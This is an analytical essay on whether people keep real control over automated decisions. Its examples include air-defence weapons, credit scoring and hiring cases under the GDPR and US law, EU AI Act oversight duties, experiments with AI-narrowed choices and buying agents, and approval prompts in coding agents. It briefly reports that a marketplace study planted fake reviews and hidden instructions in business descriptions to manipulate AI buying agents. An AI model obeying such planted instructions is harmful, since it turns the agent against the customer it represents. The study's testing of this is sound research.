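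Close-in weapons, which defend ships and bases at short range, leave even less time. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, reports that in automatic mode, many engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Suppose an operator's chance of reaching a sound judgement in *t* seconds is *t*/(60 + *t*), so that one minute gives her an even chance. Six seconds would then give her a 1 in 11 chance of using her veto when she needs it.

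Even a few minutes may not be enough. In July 1988, 14 months after the attack on the Stark and under looser rules for opening fire, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. *Machine Failing* puts the time between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire at four minutes. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it from successive readings during a fight. An engineer on the project had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. The crew went wrong by departing from the machine's data, so giving them more say would not by itself have saved the aircraft.

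If six seconds is too short for a judgement, someone has to make the useful decision earlier. A person must switch a close-in weapon to automatic, and can do so only when an attack is likely and friendly aircraft are elsewhere. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI systems that take many actions in a row, as a supplement to intervention during operation. Before the system acts, a person sets rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, and revises them after inspecting what it did.

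Limits set in advance work only as well as the categories they are written in. The batteries that fired on the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. That limit was sensible in principle, but it failed because the computer had classified a false track as a ballistic missile.

### Twenty seconds for a target

Software can also propose targets for people to attack when nothing is flying towards them. The best-known claim about how long people take to review such proposals comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that an Israeli program called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

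The Israeli military disputed this in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using an AI system to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The public evidence is therefore an officer's description of his own work and an official denial that the program had the role he described, which is not enough to establish an average review time for the campaign.

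If the officer was right, the case for short windows does not apply, because no incoming missile limited the review to 20 seconds and a delay would not by itself have put the reviewer in danger. The process he described also required his approval, so a strike would not have gone ahead if he had not responded. On the ten-level scale, this gives a person more control than Patriot's automatic mode, but he had come to approve strikes routinely, as in the last row of the table of alarms.

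Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about such weapons, has no universally accepted definition. One version they cite requires that people can make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The length of the final review cannot show whether a choice was informed. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm what analysts have spent hours checking, as the military's account would have it, but not to examine a name that nobody has checked. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know what evidence analysts had examined before the file reached the officer, and whether anything in it could have shown him that the program was wrong.

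## Credit scores and hiring filters: courts on who made the decision

When an officer approves whatever a program proposes, a court may have to determine whether the officer or the program made the decision. This question often arises in European law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may therefore try to avoid the rule by pointing to a person who gave final approval.

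### A loan refused in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not say what went into the calculation or how much each item counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

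The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22 (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023, usually called the SCHUFA case).

The Court said that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects on the person are serious enough. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA did this automatically. Whether the effects were serious depended on how lenders used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The Court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score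 is itself an automated decision.

Under this reasoning, the agency's decision is still automated even if a bank officer reviews every application, because nobody took part in calculating the score she receives. Her review could matter only if she gave the score so little weight that it no longer determined who got a loan.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the ruling puts the duty to comply with Article 22 on the agency.

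Credit scoring can still be lawful under the judgment. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated how firms use scores but not how agencies produce them.

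### An explanation the applicant can use

An Austrian case then tested what the agency has to explain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, despite the assessment. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

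An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

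Suppose the company tells an applicant she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she has lived there for five years, she can have the mistake corrected. If the six months is right, she can argue that a recent move does little to predict whether she will pay a €10 bill. She probably could not have done either with the formula alone.

A company may still object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. SCHUFA had withheld the details from OQ on grounds of trade secrecy. An agency can still make that argument after this ruling, but the authority or court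 now decides whether it succeeds.

### How to show that a bank relies on a score

Whether a SCHUFA score counts as a decision depends on how the bank uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the score counted as one only because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about refusals. Suppose SCHUFA sends identical scores to two banks, one of which refuses every low scorer while the other weighs the score as one of ten factors. SCHUFA may have made a decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, even though it did the same calculation for both. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* asks what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the judgment gives no percentage.

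A high refusal rate does not by itself show that a bank's officers defer to the credit score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores. Its officers may be following the score without looking at anything else, or they may be examining payslips and debts themselves and reaching the same answer, because an accurate score reflects the same facts. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who rubber-stamps proposals and one who knows the projects well can produce similar records.

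Comparing applicants just above and below the bank's cut-off would help separate these explanations. If the cut-off is 90, people who score 89 and 90 should have nearly the same finances. A bank that refuses 95 percent of applicants at 89 and 30 percent at 90 is letting one point decide most of these applications. If the rates are 52 and 50 percent, the officers are probably judging the applicants for themselves. A regulator could also have the bank hide the score from its officers in a random sample of cases and see how many outcomes change. Both tests would measure how much the score affected decisions, not whether it was accurate.

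A lender may reply that it relies on the score because the score is accurate. If officers who overrule it make more bad loans, giving it less weight would hurt the bank and might push some borrowers into debts they cannot pay. The Court's test also seems to penalise accuracy, since banks will follow a more accurate score more closely, which makes Article 22 more likely to apply.

This is a good argument for using scores, but not for leaving them unexplained. Suppose 200 applicants have low scores, and 60 of them would default. The bank earns €100 from each loan that is repaid and loses €1,000 on each default. Lending to all 200 would lose €46,000, so the bank is better off refusing them all, even though 140 would have repaid. Reviewing all 200 files more closely, at €40 each, would reliably identify 60 of the safe borrowers. The bank would spend €8,000 to earn €6,000, so it will not review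 them. But if a loan is worth €500 to each of those 60 people, they lose €30,000 in total.

A bank and a credit agency both want to avoid defaults, so the bank can follow the score fairly safely. A wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant, who has no say in how carefully anyone checks the score. A right to contest the score lets her start a review that the bank has no reason to do on its own.

### Reviewers who change nothing

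Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. If the reviewer's involvement is real, the article and its duties don't apply. A reviewer who approves everything costs little to employ, and if a court accepts her involvement as genuine, the company avoids the same duties.

European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data.

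The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected what looked like fraud. The drivers argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that employees on a specialist team had investigated first, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

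The appeal court disagreed, finding that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before cutting off their income. A court could expect stronger evidence of human involvement when the consequences were more serious. In a related ruling on the same day, the court also treated Uber's automatic allocation of rides and setting of fares as automated decisions about drivers.

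In Uber's case, unlike SCHUFA's, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers, so the Amsterdam court had to examine the quality of the review. In SCHUFA's case, the Court of Justice could treat the agency's score, rather than the bank's later action, as the decision. Together, the cases leave fewer ways to avoid Article 22. A nominal reviewer at the bank would not change how the agency made the score, and one at the agency would raise the same questions that Uber could not answer.

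A company can still try to make a nominal reviewer look better by sending her on a course, giving her written authority to overrule the software and requiring her to type a reason each time. None of this shows that she ever uses her authority, and a count of how often she overrules the software is as hard to interpret as a bank's refusal rate. A better test is to put a few files with known mistakes among the real ones. If she approves the closure of an account for "fraud" that was really a duplicated record, and the duplicate was on her screen, her other approvals are little evidence that she checked those files.

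Changing the law could also reduce the incentive to pretend that a person made the decision. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 so that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Companies could then automate openly more easily, and would have less to gain from a reviewer who does nothing. But more people would receive decisions that no human had considered beforehand, and would depend on their right to human review afterwards.

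### Applicants the employer never sees

An employer that uses software to sort applications may never learn whom it rejected, while a lender that follows a credit score still knows whom it refused. The GDPR's preamble cites online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of an automated decision, but most employers have a recruiter who chooses from the applications the software passes on.

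Suppose 400 younger and 100 older people apply for jobs, and are equally qualified. Software forwards a quarter of the younger applicants and a tenth of the older ones to employers.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Passed on by the software | 100 | 10 |
| Invited by the recruiter | 20 | 2 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 5% | 2% |

The recruiter invites one in five of the applicants she sees from each group, so an audit of her choices would find nothing wrong. She makes those choices herself, but an older applicant is still less than half as likely to get an interview as a younger one. The result is the same if the software ranks all 500 applicants without removing any and she stops reading after the first 110. She could open the other 390 files, so the vendor can truthfully say that it rejected no one.

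The leading American case on such software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company that makes software employers use to manage hiring. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has disabilities. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports his claim that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Rejections that fast suggest that nobody read the applications, but they do not show that an AI tool was responsible, because an employer can also reject people automatically with a simple question, such as whether they hold a licence.

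American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Mobley relied instead on employment discrimination laws, and had to show that they could apply to a company that was not going to employ him. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of his case proceed. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that Workday did. The law firm Duane Morris sets out the reasoning in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

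But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' *agent*, someone who acts on their behalf. Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* reports that she held Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Workday had argued that it only provided a tool that applied the employers' own criteria, but the judge rejected this description, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. It argued that employers delegate control over significant parts of hiring when software refers some candidates and rejects others, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII*.

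On this theory, an employer can keep the formal right to hire and still have delegated part of the decision. In the example, the recruiter chooses freely among 110 people, but the software has already rejected the other 390, which is traditionally part of hiring. The ruling decided only that the claim could proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so nobody has yet established that Workday's software rejected Mobley or anyone else.

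### Workday's case in late 2026

The plaintiffs argue that the tools have a *disparate impact*, meaning that an apparently neutral practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate. Under this theory, they do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In the 2025 executive order described in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the theory in enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

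In June 2026 the judge allowed most of a new set of claims, including one that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday had objected that California's law could not cover applicants outside the state who sought jobs outside it. According to Duane Morris's account in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs answered that the scoring and rejections originated at Workday's California headquarters. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that the judge agreed this could be enough for the law to apply. Workday said its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", and told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*).

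The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to approve much larger groups for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic discriminates. They also say the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

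Workday replied on 10 November in two filings, which the news site Bot Mutiny describes in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". The case concerns three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider again. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. On that account, a court would have to determine separately for each job who made the decision.

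How the software is configured affects who controls the result. If an employer decides that its recruiters will see only the top tenth of candidates, the employer has chosen the length of the list, but Workday's software may still determine who is on it. Fetch can instead add people whom the recruiter had forgotten, though they may crowd out new applicants. These facts could support shared responsibility, but they make it harder to reach a single answer for millions of applicants.

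Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is only weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. If employers without a feature reject 98 percent of applicants and those with it reject 99 percent, almost everyone reports the same experience, even though the feature has halved their chances. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age at both kinds of employer. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it.

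The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave them free to sue individually. Applicants who don't know whether any software scored them are unlikely to sue. The question of who rejected them might then never go to trial, even if no court accepts Workday's answer.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates such software before anyone complains about a decision. It classes programs that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. They must also be able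 to remain aware of automation bias, which the inquiries into Patriot's mistakes considered. Another article requires the employer or lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law that entered into force that month postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Until December 2027, European job and credit applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws.

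Article 14 should make a nominal reviewer harder to defend, since a company will have to show what she can see and do. But it does not require her to examine every decision, and a power to override is useful only if she knows when to use it. A credit officer can reconsider an applicant with a low score because she still has the application. The recruiter in the example sees 110 good applications and has no reason to override any of them. If the software also gave her a random tenth of the 390 it had removed, unmarked among the others, she could find out whether it was discarding people she would have invited.

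## Experiments in which software sets the menu or the order of offers

A recruiter whose software hides most applicants may miss good ones without knowing it. But a shorter menu can also help the person choosing, if the removed options are mostly bad. In a game about fighting wildfires, people did much better when software limited their moves.

### A game with some moves removed

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,600 people recruited online each played ten games about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others to healthy tiles beside them. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily, and a burning tile that the player doesn't put out burns out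 after three turns. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

Before each turn, an AI program scored every burning tile and prevented the player from selecting the low-scoring ones, which remained visible but faded. She chose freely among the rest.

The program scales its scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always keeps the best tile, and it keeps any other tile *a* if

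score(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

The number ε controls the length of the menu, and *W* is a small random boost. When ε is 1, every tile stays on the menu. When ε is close to 0, usually only the best tile stays, so the player has a formal right to choose but only one option.

Suppose five tiles are burning, and for each one the AI estimates how many more tiles the forest will lose if the player puts that one out. The table leaves out the random boost.

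| Tile | Estimated further loss | Scaled score | Stays on the menu if ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Q | 21 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| R | 22 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| S | 26 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| T | 30 | 0 | 1 |

If ε is 0.15, the player chooses between P and Q. If Q's estimated loss were 27, its score would be 0.3 and she could choose only P. The same ε therefore gives her a longer menu when several tiles are nearly as good as the best, and a shorter one when the best is much better than the rest.

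The random boost makes the menu change gradually as ε rises. Without it, Q would never appear at ε = 0.09 and would always appear at 0.10. With Straitouri and colleagues' boost, Q appears on about 5 percent of turns at 0.08, 32 percent at 0.09 and every turn at 0.10. They prove that the average result also changes gradually, which makes the best ε easier to find. Their search method tries the middle of several ranges of ε, drops the ranges that do much worse than the best one, and splits the others in half. On the data from the game, it came closer to the best ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 values.

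### What the players gained

Players did best when ε was between 0.08 and 0.12. On average, they did 29.65 percent better than with the full menu and 2.31 percent better than the AI did alone. Straitouri and colleagues measured results by a reward that is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so the percentages approximate reductions in losses. The table applies them to a player who would lose 50 tiles without help.

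| Who chooses | ε | Tiles lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | | 36.0 |
| Player with a short menu | 0.08–0.12 | 35.2 |
| Player with the full menu | 1 | 50.0 |

As the menu grew from a single tile, results first improved slightly and then became much worse. Several values of ε gave better results than either the AI or the players achieved alone. But on these figures, letting the AI play alone would have produced about 94 percent of the improvement over an unaided player.

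The gain over the AI is small, though a statistical test suggested it was unlikely to be due to chance. Straitouri and colleagues appear to have picked the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure the gain, which would tend to overstate it somewhat.

The five tiles illustrate how a shorter menu helps. Suppose the AI is right about R, S and T but has P and Q in the wrong order, because the true losses are 21 for P and 19 for Q. The player identifies the best tile on her menu half the time and otherwise picks one at random.

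| Menu | Average loss |
|---|---|
| P | 21.0 |
| P, Q | 19.5 |
| P, Q, R | 19.8 |
| P, Q, R, S | 20.5 |
| P, Q, R, S, T | 21.3 |

With two tiles on the menu, the player can correct the AI's mistake about P and Q but can't choose S or T. Bad options can do harm even if they don't mislead anyone as a decoy might, because each one is another mistake a tired or hurried player could make. In the real game, a mistake also affects later turns because the fire it lets through keeps spreading.

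A program could instead recommend a tile and let the player ignore it. She would then have to decide when to trust the program, which people often judge badly. People also differ in how they respond to advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that sometimes held back. Holding back made people more willing to accept the advice they did get if they rated their own expertise highly, and tended to make others less willing. A short menu limits players whether or not they trust the software, but it also stops them from overruling the software when they are right.

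### What the result depends on

Straitouri and colleagues trained the AI on 150,000 simulated games to save as many tiles as possible, which was also the players' goal. If a timber company supplied the software and trained it to protect only the company's trees, the same rule might rank T first and remove Q. The player would still choose freely from her menu, but the forest would lose more tiles than necessary.

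The researchers could also count the experiment's results and repeat the game. They ran 400 games for each value of ε. Nobody could rerun the war in Afghanistan to find out whether Obama would have chosen better from a shorter list. A bank can count defaults among its borrowers, but it does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Straitouri and colleagues judged ε by the players' results, so the value they chose was the best one for the players. Since the possible values include 0 and 1, a designer who measures accurately should never leave the average player worse off than with the full menu or with the AI alone. A firm that wanted quick approvals could tune ε for speed instead, and would probably settle on a shorter menu.

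The setting that is best for the group may still hurt some players. For example, a skilled player might lose 30 tiles per game with the full menu and 34 with the short one. Straitouri and colleagues also used the same ε throughout the game, and suggest that adjusting it to the situation might improve results. They caution that one toy game may be a poor guide to real decisions.

The players in this game had no information that the AI lacked, because its scores were based on the same map. A doctor may learn things from talking to a patient that are never entered into the software. Her choice from a good menu might then improve the result more than the players' choices did, but the software would also be more likely to remove the treatment she had reason to prefer.

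### Buying agents that take the first offer

Players in the wildfire game lost nothing by looking at every option before choosing, but offers in a market arrive one at a time, and a buyer can stop looking before the best one comes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents bought for customers from AI agents representing businesses. A customer might ask for a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Her agent searched for restaurants, messaged some of them, received offers with prices, and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. In a second set of experiments, the businesses were building contractors.

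The study measured what a customer gained from a purchase as

gain = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price, and *V* is what the order is worth to her, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 otherwise. If an order usually costs $10, she gains $12 from a suitable meal priced at $8, but loses $8 if that meal lacks one of her requirements.

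When the search tool supplied the three businesses that best matched a request, the better AI models got close to the highest possible total gain for customers. As the limit on ordinary search results rose from 3 to 100, the total gain fell by 4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and by 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

This may be partly because the agents rarely waited to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study, gives the share of purchases that went to the first, second and third offers an agent received.

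| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, the smallest preference for the first offer that Bansal and colleagues report. They describe the overall pattern as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality".

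The study's evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim about quality. The ratio compares how often agents took first and third offers, but the study does not describe a test in which a better offer arrived after a worse one. An agent choosing between equally good offers loses nothing by taking the first. The ratios may also be based on very few purchases. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which is consistent with as few as 15 purchases per model. If there were only 15, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 to 1 depends on a single purchase from the third business to make an offer.

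The results for longer search lists give some indirect evidence that the habit hurts customers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with long lists contact more unsuitable businesses, so their early offers are more likely to be bad. But they also think the extra information may confuse the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100 businesses with the longest list, yet its customers did worse.

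An agent that never waits gives control over timing to whichever business answers first, because that business's offer ends the search. Suppose a customer values a meal at $20, and her agent accepts the first suitable offer that leaves her any gain. A restaurant that always answers first can charge $19 and make the sale, even if a slower restaurant would have charged $8. The customer gains $1 instead of $12. Other restaurants would then benefit more from answering faster than from lowering their prices.

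Delay does not reduce the customer's gain as the study measures it, so by that measure her agent should keep looking unless the first offer might expire. The market's operator could also hold all offers for 30 seconds and then deliver them together in random order. This might remove most of the first offer's advantage, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference for any position in a list of search results. It might work less well for Qwen3-4B, which chose the last of three identical restaurants 57 percent of the time.

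Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for the fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions that Bansal and colleagues put in some business descriptions, but it still took the first offer in nearly every purchase.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Two studies from 2026 found related effects in other kinds of market, though neither repeated this experiment. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an AI agent sells to several buyers. In one example, an untrained agent pursued a buyer whose opening bid of $10.50 was slightly higher than the others. That buyer would have paid up to $25.40, but the agent ignored another who would have paid up to $40.11. After training, the agent quoted every buyer the same price and compared their replies before choosing one. In the study's examples, the trained agent captured 84.7 percent of the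 available gain and the untrained one 1.5 percent. Developers therefore seem able to correct this behavior.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer in a market of AI traders affected later ones. Traders on the same side had to improve on that offer to make a deal. Traders on the other side were free to start anywhere, but they also opened close to it.

### Accepting suggestions with and without a reason

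In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether people choose more carefully when software changes how it asks for their decision. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory, and the others recommended irrelevant data, a wrong interpretation of the results, or an unsuitable structure.

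The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. The first could accept all, some or none of the suggestions. The second decided on each suggestion separately, and the third also had to write a brief reason each time.

| How students decided | Students | Accepted all eight | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, none or some | 62 | 32% | | |
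| One by one | 65 | 31% | 65% | 81% |
| One by one, with a reason | 64 | 16% | 41% | 86% |

The blanks result from a set-up mistake that kept students in the first group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. Only their initial choice of all, none or some is usable.

Having students decide on suggestions one by one made almost no difference to how many accepted all of them, which is discouraging for any program that asks permission for each step. Asking for reasons halved that number, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that asking for reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions. The average student accepted 2.6 of the four flawed suggestions when deciding one by one, and 1.6 when giving reasons. Giving reasons did not make students reject more of the sound suggestions.

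A student who refused a suggestion kept her own draft, so the fallback was harmless, unlike Oregon's closed schools. Almost a third of the students in the first two groups still accepted every suggestion, probably because accepting took much less effort than checking. In the group that decided one by one without reasons, students who accepted all eight took a median of 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the others took about two minutes.

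Many of the written reasons had little detail, such as "worth adding" or a phrase repeated for several suggestions. Students cited a factual problem in only 14 of their reasons for rejecting the invented or misapplied theory. In another 24, they said the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and in 18 of those they gave no other reason. A student who rejects a false source only because it contradicts her argument might well accept one that supports it.

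The experiment does not show exactly why asking for reasons helped. Writing takes time, and students may read the request as a hint that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues point out that a hint alone should also have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions. They propose comparing students who write reasons with students who spend the same time writing something unrelated.

Tao and colleagues measured only which suggestions students accepted. Using fewer flawed suggestions should improve the revised proposals, but the study did not assess whether it did. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally get, so the acceptance rates do not describe everyday use. The exercise was also ungraded, and students might have checked more carefully if it had counted toward their marks.

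### Better results with less control

A menu can help a person get better results while leaving her little effective control over the outcome. The wildfire players did much better with a short menu, but they would have done almost as well by letting the AI play for them. A menu helps the chooser if her results are better, judged by her own goals, than those she would get from the full set of options. Whether she still has effective control depends on how far the outcome differs from what the software would have produced without her.

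By the second test, a student who accepted all eight suggestions had no control over the revisions, since the software would have made the same changes if nobody had asked her. The suggestions would still have served her well if they had all been sound. Removing the flawed ones would have helped her more than asking for reasons, but somebody would first have had to identify them, which Tao and colleagues could do because they had designed the flaws.

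A researcher could send a buying agent the same offers in different orders. If the agent buys from a different business each time, the order has determined the purchase. Answering first gives a business no advantage if the agent always picks the best offer.

A shortened menu that helps at first may stop helping, because the software's scores become outdated or the player becomes more skilled. The game's designers could check by giving players the full menu in a random tenth of their games. If players did just as well in those games, they would no longer need the restriction. But players who rarely see a full menu may become worse at using one, and the comparison would then make the short menu look better than it is.

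## Coding agents that ask permission: thousands of approvals

The students each judged only eight of GPT-4.1's suggestions, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may have to answer hundreds of requests for approval a day. A *coding agent* is an AI model with tools for reading and changing files and running commands. The programmer describes a task, such as making a web page load faster. The agent makes a plan, which it may show her, and then proposes commands one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. She approves or refuses each command.

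*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who requested a task, the agent that chose an action, the program that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate. If a programmer approves a command to delete a customer database, the deletion goes through on her authority, even though the agent proposed it.

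Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic and run by its Claude models. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent used to ask before every file change and every *shell command*, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. It then waited for the user, who could take as long as she liked, refuse with little consequence, or tell it to do something else. Her formal position was much stronger than that of an Oregon voter or a Patriot crew, but she had to answer so many requests that she might stop paying attention.

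### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks this suggests many users click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

This figure, like a bank's refusal rate, could come from careful or careless reviewers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who reads every command refuses those 30, while a user who refuses 30 at random stops about one dangerous command. Both approve 97 percent. If only five commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent.

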